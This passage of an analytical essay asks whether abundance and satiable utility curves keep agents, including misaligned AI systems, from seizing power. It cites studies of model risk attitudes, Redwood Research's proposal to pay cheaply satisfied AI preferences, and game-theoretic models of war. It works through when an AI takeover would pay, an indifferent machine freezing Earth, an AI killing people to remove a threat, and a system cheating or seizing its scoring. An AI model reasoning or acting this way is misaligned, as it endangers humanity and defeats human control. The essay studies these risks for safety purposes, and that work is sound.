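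Tyssedal admits that always putting rank first is a strong assumption, made for simplicity. He thinks it is most reasonable when the rewards for being on top are very large and a few winners keep them for a long time. He also thinks rank can help cooperation, because hunters who keep working together will pull ahead of others who don't. This helps when there are many agents, but it helps less between two superpowers, since they have nobody else to outrank.

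Rank often matters because it gives access to scarce goods. Tyssedal cites the economist Fred Hirsch on goods whose supply doesn't grow with demand, such as attractive jobs, urban property and land for leisure. New planets would not provide a second Jerusalem or more seats on an existing governing council. Two parties who want the same unique thing still compete for a fixed resource, however rich they otherwise become.

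A desire for power over other people is a bigger problem for the argument than a desire for rank. An agent that wants only to rule everyone gets nothing it wants from either a peaceful division or a failed grab, so sharing is worth no more to it than failure, and the break-even probability is zero. It can be restrained only if failure would bring something it dreads more than sharing, such as prison or death. Abundance might supply hired servants or obedient machines, but an agent that wants to dominate its actual rivals is unlikely to accept them as a substitute.

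Moral and ideological aims can be as hard to satisfy as selfish ones. Someone who wants there to be as many happy people as possible has nearly linear utility in resources, because every further star can support more of them. Someone who wants the whole world to live by one creed will count every independent region as a loss, whatever its size. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that a common-sense utopia, meaning a society like ours with its worst flaws removed and plenty of what we now want, may improve on today's world only slightly compared with the best futures we could achieve. In his illustration, a future in which humanity survives has less than a tenth of the value of the best feasible one. If an agent agreed, and was certain that its own rule would bring about the best future, it would value peace at 0.1 and victory at 1. If it valued failure at 0, a 10% chance of success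 would be enough to justify a power grab.

MacAskill does not draw this conclusion. He denies that people should maximise the good by any means whatever, lists reducing the concentration of power among the promising ways to improve the future, and thinks that committing now to one vision would be a great mistake. His reasons for humility also apply to a would-be benevolent dictator, who should put the value of his own victory well below 1 if he doubts his idea of the best future. But a zealot does not have these doubts, and abundance gives him no reason to develop them.

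An agent that is easily satisfied with good outcomes may still have an unlimited aversion to bad ones. Forethought recommends that AI systems have the utility function $u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$, where *w* is wealth and *α* sets how quickly utility levels off. This function has an upper bound but no lower bound. In Forethought's example, an AI system with this function that likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue ones to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Forethought argues that such an agent will often prefer a peaceful payment to seizing power to rule out a catastrophe, if the payment would probably let it make the catastrophe less bad. An attempt to seize power may fail, and the agent cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it. This argument works only where a modest payment can make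 the feared outcome less bad, and a small sum would do little to help a government that fears annihilation by a rival.

### Paying a resource-hungry agent

An agent with linear utility may still be open to a deal. At large scale, its break-even probability of winning equals its share. With 50% of the total, it will try to take everything whenever it expects better than even odds, but with 99% it will hold back unless it is more than 99% sure of winning. If everyone else has resource-satiable desires, they can offer it 99%, because the remaining 1% of the reachable stars is still more than a million stars each. In theory, then, a world with one insatiable agent and many satiable ones can be peaceful, as long as the satiable ones don't insist on equality.

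Forethought gives several reasons why people might refuse such a deal with a misaligned AI system, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend. Its example is a system that cares only about paperclips, has linear utility and sees a 50% chance of taking over. To keep it peaceful, people would have to offer it more than half the universe, all of which would end up as paperclips. With that much wealth, the system might soon be strong enough to take the rest. It also might not believe such a large offer.

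Forethought contrasts this with a system that has the bounded curve and an *α* of 0.01 per dollar. Even if the system thinks that people have only a 51% chance of keeping their word, it will choose a promise of about $394 over a 50% chance of owning the universe. With a much gentler curve, where *α* is one ten-thousandth as large, the promise still needs to be only about $3.94 million.

Restraint also fails if utility levels off too quickly, because the agent will then prefer a nearly certain $10 from theft to an uncertain $394 from honest work. Such an agent has no interest in a power grab, but restraint includes not taking small things by force or fraud, and for that the agent has to care about more than the first few dollars.

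### One hungry desire among many

So far each agent has had a single desire. Most real agents have several, and their utility may be roughly a sum of terms, one for each desire. If so, their behaviour at small scale is a poor guide to their behaviour at large scale.

Suppose an agent has the bounded curve from the table, plus a linear desire so weak that each unit adds only a millionth of a point: $u(x) = x/(x+1) + x/1{,}000{,}000$. In a thousandfold expansion with an equal split, the linear desire hardly matters, and the break-even probability is 99.8%. In a millionfold expansion it drops to 70%, and in a billionfold expansion to 50%, the same as for an agent with no satiable desires. Past a certain point, more abundance gives this agent less reason for restraint, because the bounded desire is almost completely fulfilled in every outcome except failure, while the linear desire adds more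 utility with every extra unit.

Some writers on AI risk think this will be the normal case. They argue that if training gives a mind a hundred different wants, at least one will probably be a want about the world at large that a bit more energy could always satisfy slightly better. If the wants are independent and each has a 1% chance of being like this, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. If each has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is over 99%.

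This argument proves less than it seems to, because an agent with a logarithmic desire can also always do slightly better with more, and a logarithmic desire passes the test. It gives the agent a reason to collect stars that nobody owns, but not to risk a vast share in a fight. To overturn restraint, the extra desire must stay strong at enormous scale, as a linear desire does, and it must add to the agent's other desires. If the agent's overall utility is bounded, no single desire can raise it without limit. Nobody knows how the desires of future AI systems will combine.

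Forethought faces a more practical version of the same problem. Training AI systems to value a limited number of "points", instead of giving them real resources, would offer no protection if they also cared about something else, such as paperclips, and were close to risk-neutral about it. Forethought therefore proposes training the system's attitude to resources in general. Nearly every goal needs resources, so in its view a system that treats them as having quickly diminishing value, and knows what they can be used for, must have final goals consistent with that attitude.

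A sceptic might reply that tests with small sums can't detect a faint linear desire. The mixed agent above would pass every test up to a thousand units, yet its break-even probability would still fall to 50% at a billion. Similarly, a modest official may have a private vision for humanity that others can't detect because it never affects his behaviour until he has the means to carry it out.

### The contented agent's successor

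Even an agent that has enough may pose a risk to others. A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough by its own standard. One such plan, and possibly the easiest, is to build a machine that pursues the same goal without limit. The satisficer might therefore build one, and everyone else would have to deal with it.

Whether a contented agent has a reason for restraint depends on what "contented" means. A pure satisficer has no reason to prefer the dangerous plan or to avoid it, so any restraint it shows is accidental. An agent that maximises a bounded utility does have a reason to avoid the plan, because it cares about even small risks to what it has. On the bounded curve in the table, at a thousandfold expansion, a half share gives it 99.9% of the utility of total victory. If there were more than about a 0.15% chance that an unlimited successor would turn on it and send it back to where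 it started, building one would be worse than taking the half share, even if the successor was otherwise sure to win everything.

Forethought also argues that an agent with its recommended utility curve would have little reason to change itself. The agent's choices satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, so nobody can drain its resources through a cycle of trades that it would accept. Some risk-averse agents become bolder when they expect to face the same gamble many times, because they expect their luck to even out, but this agent does not. Forethought admits that real systems could only approximate such preferences.

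Even if one agent is content with what it has, somebody else may build one that wants more. A company may find that a more driven system earns more, and an easygoing ruler may have an ambitious heir. Vallstrom suggests that diminishing returns could explain why we see no civilisations that have spread across whole galaxies, since they would gain so little by it. But this explanation requires every civilisation able to spread, and every group that broke away from one, to be content with little, because a single exception could fill a galaxy in a few million years. An agent's contentment is therefore evidence about how it will behave while it stays in charge, but much weaker evidence about how its successors will behave.

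### Measurements of AI systems

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tested language models' attitudes to risk by offering them choices between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds, and finding the sure amount at which each model switched. In one test the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, with an expected value of 10. Older OpenAI models were fairly cautious, with GPT-4.1 switching at about 7.6 tokens. GPT-5.6 switched at about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral on the test's coarse scale. Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models increasingly just calculate the gamble's expected value and choose whichever option is worth more.

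That looks like linear utility, which gives an agent the least reason for restraint. But tokens in a game have no use, so it isn't clear what else a model should do with them. A test with dollars is more informative. Here the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. At $10, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral, and Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of the expected value for certainty. At $10 million, the share given up had risen to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 15% for Opus 5 and Gemini, and 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout.

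These discounts can be compared with the curves above, though Mikaelson and colleagues do not do so. If an agent counts only the prize and has no other wealth, a square-root curve gives a discount of about 7% on this gamble, and a logarithmic curve about 13%. The curve −1/*x*, which is bounded above, gives 25%. So at $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol is close to the square-root agent, whose break-even probability never exceeds 71%. Opus 5 and Gemini are slightly more cautious than the logarithmic agent, and Sonnet 5 is close to a bounded one. All four become more cautious as the stakes rise, which is the direction the argument from abundance requires.

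These results support only tentative conclusions. Ten million dollars is tiny next to a solar system, and the choices were hypothetical. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate a dislike of risk from a lack of use for more money, and that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own. They tested only even odds, whereas a power grab might be very unlikely or almost certain to succeed. Kimi K3's choices also depended on who benefited. It switched at 9.6 tokens when it chose for itself and at about 7.8 when it chose for a person, so the caution users see may differ from what a system would apply to its own prospects.

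Other studies support the idea that models have fairly steady attitudes to risk, but not that these attitudes reveal a utility curve. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compares models on three different tasks and finds that those that are more cautious on one task tend to be more cautious on the others. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) finds that gambling increased from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. Over those versions, loss aversion fell sharply, while measured risk aversion did not change significantly. A model can therefore gamble more without valuing large prizes any differently.

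Developers may also be able to choose the curve. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of an agent with Forethought's bounded curve and trained four models to behave as if they had the description in front of them. The two Gemma models took on the character almost completely, and the two Qwen models much less so. In the Gemma models, the caution about money carried over strongly to computing time, but more weakly to lives saved and to money for somebody else. Training that carries over unevenly like this might produce a mixed agent, with one desire that soon levels off and another that doesn't.

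Dhoot and colleagues also report that, as a side effect of the training, all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. An agent with modest, immediate wants has less reason to seize cosmic resources, but also less reason to wait for a share of them. On whether such training would hold when everything is at stake, they cite earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which caution learned with small sums carried over only partly to astronomical ones. Those experiments used only written questions, and nobody can safely test a system by giving it a real chance to take over the world.

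## What a grab costs and how likely it is to succeed

To compare a grab with restraint, the agent has to know its utility curve and estimate its chance of winning, the damage a fight would do, what it would have left if it lost, and what it would actually receive if it held back.

### Two rivals of similar strength

Suppose two parties can divide some total peacefully or fight a war that would destroy a fraction *d* of it. A party whose peaceful share is *s* gains nothing even from certain victory if *d* is at least 1 − *s*, because what survives is no larger than that share. If the peaceful split is equal, neither party gains by winning a war that destroys half the total. A party offered only 1% would still gain from any victory that left more than 1% intact.

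In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, Salib imagines people and misaligned AI systems living apart. People could "give them Jupiter", or the two sides could split everything within reach. He thinks this is better than a war of extermination even if the sides never trade, because weapons use up resources and fighting destroys resources.

That is convincing for wealth on Earth but much less so for the cosmic endowment, because a war here can't damage distant galaxies, only delay their settlement. Even a war that set civilisation back by 10,000 years would reduce what a patient victor eventually gets by only about two parts in a million. The larger the future an agent considers, the less this damage matters to it. The exception is the risk that the war leaves no victor, which the agent should count as part of its chance of failure.

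If both parties have linear utility and the loser gets nothing, the first will accept any share above *p*(1 − *d*), where *p* is its chance of winning. The second will accept anything above (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These demands add up to 1 − *d*, so there is always a deal that both prefer to fighting. With *p* at 70% and *d* at 20%, the first party wants at least 56% and the second at least 24%, which leaves 20% to bargain over. But this assumes they agree about the odds. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each demands 56%, and no division can satisfy both.

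Agents with diminishing returns accept a smaller peaceful share. The table gives the smallest peaceful share that each agent would prefer to a grab. It uses the earlier set-up, in which each party starts with half a unit and a loser ends up with that half unit again, and assumes that the war does no damage.

| Chance of winning | Linear, thousandfold | Logarithmic, thousandfold | Logarithmic, $10^{20}$-fold | Bounded, thousandfold |
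|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2% | almost 0% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 47% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 99% | 99% | 93% | 63% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 95% | 60% |

If a grab had a 90% chance of success, a logarithmic agent that could gain all the reachable stars would accept less than 1% of them instead of trying. At 99.9%, even the bounded agent would want more than half of the total to hold back. If success were certain, all four agents would want everything.

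Shulman was mainly concerned with the upper part of this range, where an AI system could plausibly threaten humanity but couldn't be confident of winning. He pointed out that lowering the system's chance of success also gives it less reason to try. For example, a linear system that expects 40% of the total in peace will attack if it has a 50% chance of winning, but not if it has a 30% chance. That reduction in its chance of winning lowers the probability of a successful takeover from 50% to zero.

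### What failure leaves and what peace delivers

Deterrence fails if an agent expects peace to be as bad for it as defeat. A ruler who expects to go to prison when he leaves office loses little by attempting a coup, and an AI system that expects its developers to delete it whatever it does loses nothing by rebelling. Treating peaceful agents harshly therefore weakens restraint, just as treating failed rebels leniently does.

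An offer of good treatment also has to be believable. Suppose the agent thinks the other side will keep its word with probability *q*, and that a broken promise would leave it no better off than a failed grab. Its break-even probability is then

$$p^* = q \times \frac{S - F}{W - F}$$

An agent might need a 99% chance of success to attempt a grab if it were certain the offer would be honored. If it thinks the offer has only a 50% chance of being honored, it needs just a 49.5% chance of success. Of Shulman's two measures, building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy raises the fraction, and making credible commitments raises *q*. The required chance of success is the product of the two, so a system that is easy to satisfy is still dangerous if it doesn't trust the offer, and so is one that trusts the offer but wants everything.

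Salib and Goldstein (2026), in the *Virginia Law Review*, propose using the law to make commitments between people and AI systems credible. They would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that the two sides could make many small trades that benefit both. They argue that this would change each side's best strategy, because long-run trade creates a great deal of value and violence destroys it. They warn that these rights are "not a panacea" and identify many ways in which catastrophic conflict could still arise. One limit is that a court can protect a contract only while both sides need or fear the court.

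### Paying AI systems that want little

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* turns Shulman's first measure into a procedure. Training may give an AI system preferences its developers never intended, and some of these may take almost no resources to satisfy. For example, a system might want a high score on each task. Developers could give it the top score, and even compute the resulting update to the model, without ever deploying the updated version. If they refused, the system would have a reason to get high scores by cheating or taking control of the scoring.

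To set the payment, developers have the system choose between a guaranteed payment and a lottery with a 99% chance of the cheap thing it wants most and a 1% chance of a neutral outcome. They adjust the payment until the system is roughly indifferent, then provide it during normal use as long as they don't catch the system undermining their control. In theory, a system with only cheap wants will then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times the probability it assigns to the developers continuing to pay. If it puts that probability at 90%, the threshold is about 89%.

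Finding out what a system wants may be difficult. When Redwood Research tried a version of this on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having hidden preferences of this kind, though in one run it reluctantly picked a $50 donation to charity. A system that does have such preferences may keep quiet because it expects disapproval or doubts that the offer is real.

The payments also do nothing about ambitious wants. If easily satisfied wants drive 90% of a system's behaviour and a desire for power drives the other 10%, satisfying the first group could leave the desire for power as the main driver of its behaviour. Redwood Research compares this to a regime whose well-fed opponents have more time and energy to organise a rebellion. Satisfying the easier wants still helps a little, because the system would lose its payments if the developers caught it attempting a grab.

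The agent also acts on its own estimate of its chances, which may be wrong. Redwood Research notes that current AI systems often confidently take on problems that are too hard for them, and an equally overconfident system might attempt a takeover that was likely to fail. A lottery with stated odds may not show how a system handles doubts about its own ability. A system also has reason to doubt its developers' promises, because the developers can shape much of what it believes, and its doubts may grow if it thinks they will soon stop needing its trust.

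Redwood Research's central case for the payments is a system that mostly wants to help and can't yet plausibly overpower its developers, but whose drive to score well makes its safety research sloppy. The main benefit of paying such a system may be better work. Redwood does not expect the payments to restrain a system vastly more powerful than humanity, so they are most useful where a takeover would probably fail anyway.

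### When success is certain

A decisive advantage is a lead so large that no one can resist the agent that holds it. If such an agent would also lose nothing by winning, abundance alone can't restrain it.

The formal model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares gives the same result for trade. Its agents cooperate only while cooperation brings them more than they could get by force. Tarsney finds the behaviour of weaker agents harder to predict, because we can't always tell which of their options brings more power without knowing what they want.

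A much-discussed example in the debate about AI is a machine that has surrounded the Sun with collectors and has no feelings about people either way. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky. If the machine left a gap so that sunlight could still reach the Earth, it would lose that fraction of the energy it collects. Somebody with $170 billion could easily afford to give the same fraction, $77, to a stranger, but his wealth doesn't give him a reason to do it. Likewise, the machine has no reason to leave the gap and a very small reason to close it, so it closes the gap and the Earth freezes.

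To spare the Earth, the machine would have to give up more than the sunlight that reaches it, because the collectors would give off heat that the machine would have to keep away from the planet. It might also have to build more slowly at first to keep the Earth habitable. If that took an extra month, it would lose about one part in 60 billion of the reachable galaxies. The sunlight itself is about five parts in $10^{30}$ of the output of $10^{20}$ stars. These losses are all tiny, but an indifferent agent gets nothing in return for them.

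### Why trade does not keep the weak alive

Some people hope that a powerful machine would profit more from trading with us than from robbing us. They appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The gains come from differences in how much of one good each party gives up to make another.

Suppose a machine can make 100 chips or 100 bolts an hour, and a person can make one chip or four bolts. They agree to trade two bolts for each chip. In an hour the person makes four bolts and swaps them for two chips, twice as many as she could have made herself. The machine gives up two chips for four bolts, which would have taken it as long to make as four chips. Both gain from the trade, as the principle implies.

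But the person also uses land and sunlight. If the machine could use them to make one extra chip an hour, it would do better to leave her alone and keep its profit of two chips. If they could power a second machine that made 100 chips an hour, it would do better to take them. Comparative advantage compares trade with no trade and assumes both parties go on existing, so it doesn't settle whether one could gain more by taking what the other lives on.

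The person can also lose out without any theft. If the machine can outbid her for farmland, she may not earn enough to eat, even though every trade she makes is voluntary. Similarly, when cars replaced horses, many horses were no longer worth their feed. *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that the horses that outlasted their economic use are still around because some people like having them.

Thompson (2025) is more hopeful. In his economic model, a misaligned superintelligence that wants to acquire wealth stops short of taking everything under surprisingly weak conditions. If people can flee to a rival superintelligence, competition for them limits how much each superintelligence can take. If there is only one, it has an interest in everything people produce, so it taxes them instead of taking all they have. Even if it has no long-term stake, people can withhold their future output, which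 gives it a reason to trade on credit instead of stealing.

All three mechanisms depend on the value of what people produce. If people produce 100 units a year and the superintelligence takes 40 of them, that income is worth 800 units at a 5% discount rate. The superintelligence would therefore lose by wrecking the economy for a one-off gain of 300. But if it could get 200 units a year from the same land and energy by replacing the people with machines, that income would be worth 4,000, and its interest in human output would no longer protect them. Thompson's argument is therefore strongest when AI systems still need human labour and weakest in the distant future that the argument from abundance relies on.

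### Whether a little concern is enough

The example of the Sun assumes complete indifference to people. A common reply is that even the faintest concern for them would change the result, because sparing them would take so little of the agent's resources. Humanity spends far more than a trillionth of its income (about $100 a year) on many causes that bring it no material benefit.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* develops this reply. It suggests that AI systems might care about us roughly as much as we would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, either because they were trained on human writing or because attempts to give them good values partly succeeded. Most people wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them took very few resources and carried no risk. The essay also argues that such AI systems would have no motive for mistreating us. People make farm animals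 suffer as a side effect of getting something from them, but technologically mature AI systems would need nothing from us.

Critics answer that sparing humanity is only one of a great many things that would take an equally small share of an agent's resources. Someone with $170 billion could make only about two billion gifts of $77, and far more than two billion possible gifts exist. He may be generous, but he will spend the money on causes he cares about. A machine could also care about something to do with people without wanting actual people to live well. *But why would the AI kill us?* says the machine would have to enjoy having us around more than it would enjoy whatever puppets it could build from our parts. And if sparing us takes almost no resources, even a slight dislike of us could be enough for the machine not to do it.

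This reply is plausible, but it concedes that the agent's values must include some kindness. Abundance only reduces the share of the agent's resources that kindness takes up. The reply also defends only a small allowance, which Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn called epsilon-magnanimity. The essay's title refers to a future in which people survive, perhaps very comfortably, but AI systems keep nearly all of the reachable galaxies.

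### The costs of violence

Another reply appeals only to self-interest. People will fight for their lives, killing them may break rules that other agents enforce, and an agent that preys on the weak may lose the trust of others. The United States could easily conquer Costa Rica, which has no army, but it has little reason to try because it would lose more than it gained.

Even a tiny loss can deter a grab. If the machine would gain only 4.5 ten-billionths of its income from the Earth's sunlight, resistance that used up a billionth of its income would be enough to deter it. Whether a grab is worthwhile then depends on whether the tiny gain exceeds the tiny loss. Pessimists expect advanced technology to make killing possible with very few resources, for example through an engineered disease that spreads around the world before anyone notices symptoms. An agent that could do this would face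 no real resistance.

The deterrent then has to come from the law and other agents' opinions. These may be enough if several AI systems of similar strength depend on the same property rules and would expect a breach against people to lead to breaches against themselves. But the systems could also protect one another's property and leave people out. European settlers in the Americas kept contracts among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there.

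Several competing systems may be even more dangerous than one. In Thompson's model, competition helps people because the rivals want what people produce. If the rivals are instead racing each other to the stars, a lead of a few days may bring a much larger share of the resources there, and a system that leaves people's land and energy alone could lose the race. It could lose nearly everything through the month's delay that would make almost no difference to a lone machine.

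### The danger of leaving a rival alive

A powerful agent may have a stronger motive for a grab than wanting our sunlight, because a civilisation that has just built one superintelligence might build another. Suppose that people, if the machine left them alone, would have a one-in-a-million chance of eventually overthrowing it. For an agent with linear utility, the expected loss is a millionth of everything it expects to own. If it expects to own the Sun's output, this loss is about 2,200 times the value of the Earth's sunlight. If it expects to own $10^{20}$ stars, the loss is more than $10^{23}$ times that value.

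A satiated agent can still have this motive. Under the bounded utility curve described earlier, extra sunlight adds almost nothing to a rich agent's utility, but losing its fortune would be a disaster. It may therefore have no interest in our property and still want us gone because it fears losing its own.

The machine could instead keep us under guard. Several machine guards for every person would use little of a star's resources. Optimists guess that much less than a trillionth of an advanced civilisation's resources would be enough to bring the chance of serious trouble from humanity well below one in a billion. Taking a trillionth and one in a billion as upper limits, the guards, the remaining risk and the sunlight together would reduce the machine's expected resources by about one part in 700 million. A similar fraction of the world economy would be roughly $150,000 a year. An indifferent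 machine would still gain that fraction by killing everyone, if it could do so without risk. A machine with slight concern for people could easily give it up, and a cautious one might prefer to if an attack had more than about a one-in-700-million chance of ending in its own defeat.

Protecting people is much harder before the agent has secured its lead. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that a takeover might kill many people because killing them may make success more likely or help the AI systems keep power afterwards. Failed attempts may also kill many people. Later, industrial growth could make the Earth uninhabitable if the systems cared too little to prevent it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also places the main danger of extinction before AI systems have an overwhelming advantage, when preserving humanity would still take substantial resources or be risky for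 them.

This complicates Shulman's point about uncertain success. An AI system with a moderate chance of winning has less reason to attack than one that is sure to win. But if it does attack, it has more reason to be ruthless, because leaving its opponents alive would be too dangerous.

### Whether defence can make unequal parties safe

Drexler answers that the parties could make themselves secure even with very unequal resources. Whether this works depends on why the stronger side might attack.

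His answer works better against greed than it may seem to, because a thief can gain no more than the victim owns, so a poor victim needs to impose only a small cost. Suppose an attacker has to spend ten times as much as the defender to break through. A defender that puts a tenth of its wealth into defence can then make conquest cost as much as everything it owns. This holds even if the attacker is a trillion times as rich. A defender whose resources produce income for a very long time needs to spend more on defence, since a patient attacker will spend up to the total income it expects to collect.

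The same defences are far too weak to deter an attacker that acts out of fear, because the amount it will spend to remove a threat depends on how much it owns. In the example of the Sun, removing a one-in-a-million threat was worth 2,200 times as much as the Earth's sunlight. If people put a tenth of their wealth into defence, they would deter the attacker only if it had to spend 22,000 times as much as they did, rather than ten times. This ratio rises as the attacker gets richer, so continued growth makes the problem worse.

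The weaker side therefore has to be both hard to conquer and unable to threaten anyone. Shelters and shields help more than missiles do, although a shield can also protect someone who is preparing an attack. People might agree not to build a rival superintelligence and to let the stronger side inspect their laboratories. But inspectors could learn how to get past the defences, and the agreement would have to survive later shifts in power.

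Drexler's answer is most plausible for parties that start close enough in strength to build and test their defences together. Once one party has a decisive advantage, the others can no longer force it to allow defences that would work against it, so they would have to rely on its goodwill or on its own reasons for wanting them to be safe.

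## Whether a long horizon favours peace or war

An agent that holds back has to rely on the other side to keep the peace afterwards. A long future might make this safer, because anyone who breaks a deal today risks losing many years of profitable dealing. This reasoning works if the parties are sure to keep meeting. But if one of them can win permanently, a long future also makes the prize bigger, which can give a patient agent a reason to fight.

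### How repetition supports cooperation

The usual model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two parties. In each round, each party either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both cheat, they get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, cheating scores higher whatever the other party does. In a long series, each party can cooperate until the other cheats, then cheat in every round after that.

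Let *δ* be the weight a party gives to the next round, with the present round counting as 1. It combines the party's patience with its estimate of the chance that there will be a next round. Against an opponent who follows the rule, a party that always cooperates gets 3 in every round, while one that cheats gets 5 once and 1 from then on. Cooperating is at least as good if

$$\delta \ge \frac{\text{temptation} - \text{reward}}{\text{temptation} - \text{punishment}} = \frac{5 - 3}{5 - 1} = \frac{1}{2}$$

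At a weight of 0.8, endless cooperation is worth 15 and cheating is worth 9. At a weight of 0.2, cooperation is worth 3.75 and cheating is worth 5.25, so the party cheats.

Abundance alone does not lower this threshold, which stays at one half even if every payoff grows a thousandfold. Satiation lowers it to a quarter if the original payoffs are amounts of resources and utility follows the bounded curve *x*/(*x* + 1), because the two extra units from cheating then add much less utility than the cheat loses in each later round.

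People seem to behave roughly as this theory predicts. In Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, people played prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory, and chance decided after each round whether there would be another. The prospect of further rounds significantly reduced cheating, by close to the predicted amount.

However, patience only makes cooperation possible. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996) brings together results showing that, when the future matters enough, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, which is a pattern of play that no party can improve on by changing its own behaviour alone. Two very patient parties may cheat each other for ever. Or one may cheat in every third round while the other puts up with it, because an average payoff of 2 is still better than the 1 it would get if both always cheated.

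Cooperation of this kind also requires that the parties meet again, that each can see what the other did, and that neither can eliminate the other. Slow detection makes cooperation harder even for patient parties. If a cheater can collect 5 for ten rounds before the punishment starts, the threshold for cooperation rises from 0.5 to about 0.93. With the same payoffs, settlements a million light years apart, which need two million years to respond to a breach, would have to discount the future by less than about one part in three million a year.

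A worse problem is that one side may be able to eliminate the other. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who prefer living in peace to a gunfight. With no sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. How long they expect to live as neighbours makes no difference, because a dead man can't retaliate.

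### When victory is permanent

Suppose a party gets 3 a year for ever if it keeps the peace. If it attacks, it gets nothing this year but eliminates its rival and gets 5 a year from then on. Attacking means giving up 3 now to gain an extra 2 in every later year, which is worthwhile if *δ* is above 0.6, so only a sufficiently patient party attacks. If the attack has only an 80% chance of success and failure leaves nothing, *δ* has to be above 0.75. If the chance is below 60%, the attack isn't worthwhile however patient the party is.

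*Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) models war between two sides that know all the relevant facts and make no mistakes. In the short run, both would do better to settle. But a side that gets ahead today will find it easier to stay ahead tomorrow, so settling means giving up the chance of a permanent lead as well as sharing what is available now.

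An earlier model is even harder to reconcile with the argument from abundance. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, find that the waste from conflict rises with how much the parties value the future, how fast their resources can grow, how much they start with, and how effective conflict is. The argument from abundance depends on the first three. But the parties in the model can't settle, so it shows that patient parties with good prospects will spend more on a conflict they are already in, and gives little evidence on whether they would reject a peace agreement.

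Even a stable peace can be expensive if both sides have to stay armed. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that a state may prefer a war to paying for deterrence for ever. Suppose two equal rivals produce 1 unit a year between them, and each spends 0.1 on weapons and keeps 0.4. A war would use up all of this year's output, but the winner would then own all future output and need no weapons. At even odds, each side can expect an average of 0.5 a year from next year on. A risk-neutral party will fight if *δ* is above 0.8, although a treaty that abolished the weapons would give each side 0.5 a year straight away.

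A rival may also be worth keeping for what it can contribute. *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib's defence of markets and democracy for the far future, argues that even two civilisations with linear utility and no discounting can gain from trade. One might specialise in propulsion and the other in turning matter into computers. Going from half the speed of light to 99% of it raises the number of reachable galaxies about 35-fold, so even half of them would be far more than all those reachable at the lower speed. But a faster probe needs inventing only once, and after that the rival that invented it is no longer needed for that purpose.

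### Why rational parties fail to make a deal

War destroys things, so if the parties agree about their odds, there is always some division of the stakes that both prefer to fighting. Fearon asks why rational parties would ever fail to agree on one, and he finds two basic explanations.

One is that each side has reason to hide or exaggerate what it knows about its own strength and resolve. In his model, one state decides how much to take and the other decides whether to fight over it. Letting the second state announce its intentions beforehand changes nothing if the announcement involves no risk or sacrifice, because a weak state would make the same threats as a strong one. To be believed, a state has to risk or sacrifice something, for example by mobilising troops, which can itself lead to war.

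Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese couldn't correct the Russians' mistake by talking. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and Japan would have hurt its chances by explaining how it planned to win.

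A long future probably makes this problem worse in one respect. Fearon notes that a small state may fight a war it expects to lose, as Finland did against the Soviet Union, to show others that it is hard to subjugate. The longer a state expects to need such a reputation, the more it should be willing to sacrifice for one.

Powell doubts that hidden information can explain the longest wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and by then the fighters usually knew a good deal about each other. He also argues that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims, because it realised it would never be willing to satisfy him.

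The other explanation is the commitment problem. Both sides may know everything relevant and still fight, because the side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to keep today's bargain. In Fearon's account, a declining state may fight to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

### A rising rival in numbers

Suppose A and B together produce 1 unit a year. A would win a war with probability 0.7 this year, but only 0.3 from next year on. A war destroys 20% of all output, now and in the future, and the winner takes the rest. Both have linear utility.

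If A fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56 a year. If it waits, the most B can give it this year is the whole unit. From next year on, B will concede only what A could get by fighting, which by then is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24 a year. A therefore prefers war if

$$\frac{0.56}{1-\delta} > 1 + \frac{0.24\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

War is worth more to A than the most it could get from peace whenever *δ* is above about 0.58. When *δ* is 0.5, war is worth 1.12 to A and peace is worth up to 1.24. When *δ* is 0.9, war is worth 5.6 and peace is worth at most 3.16.

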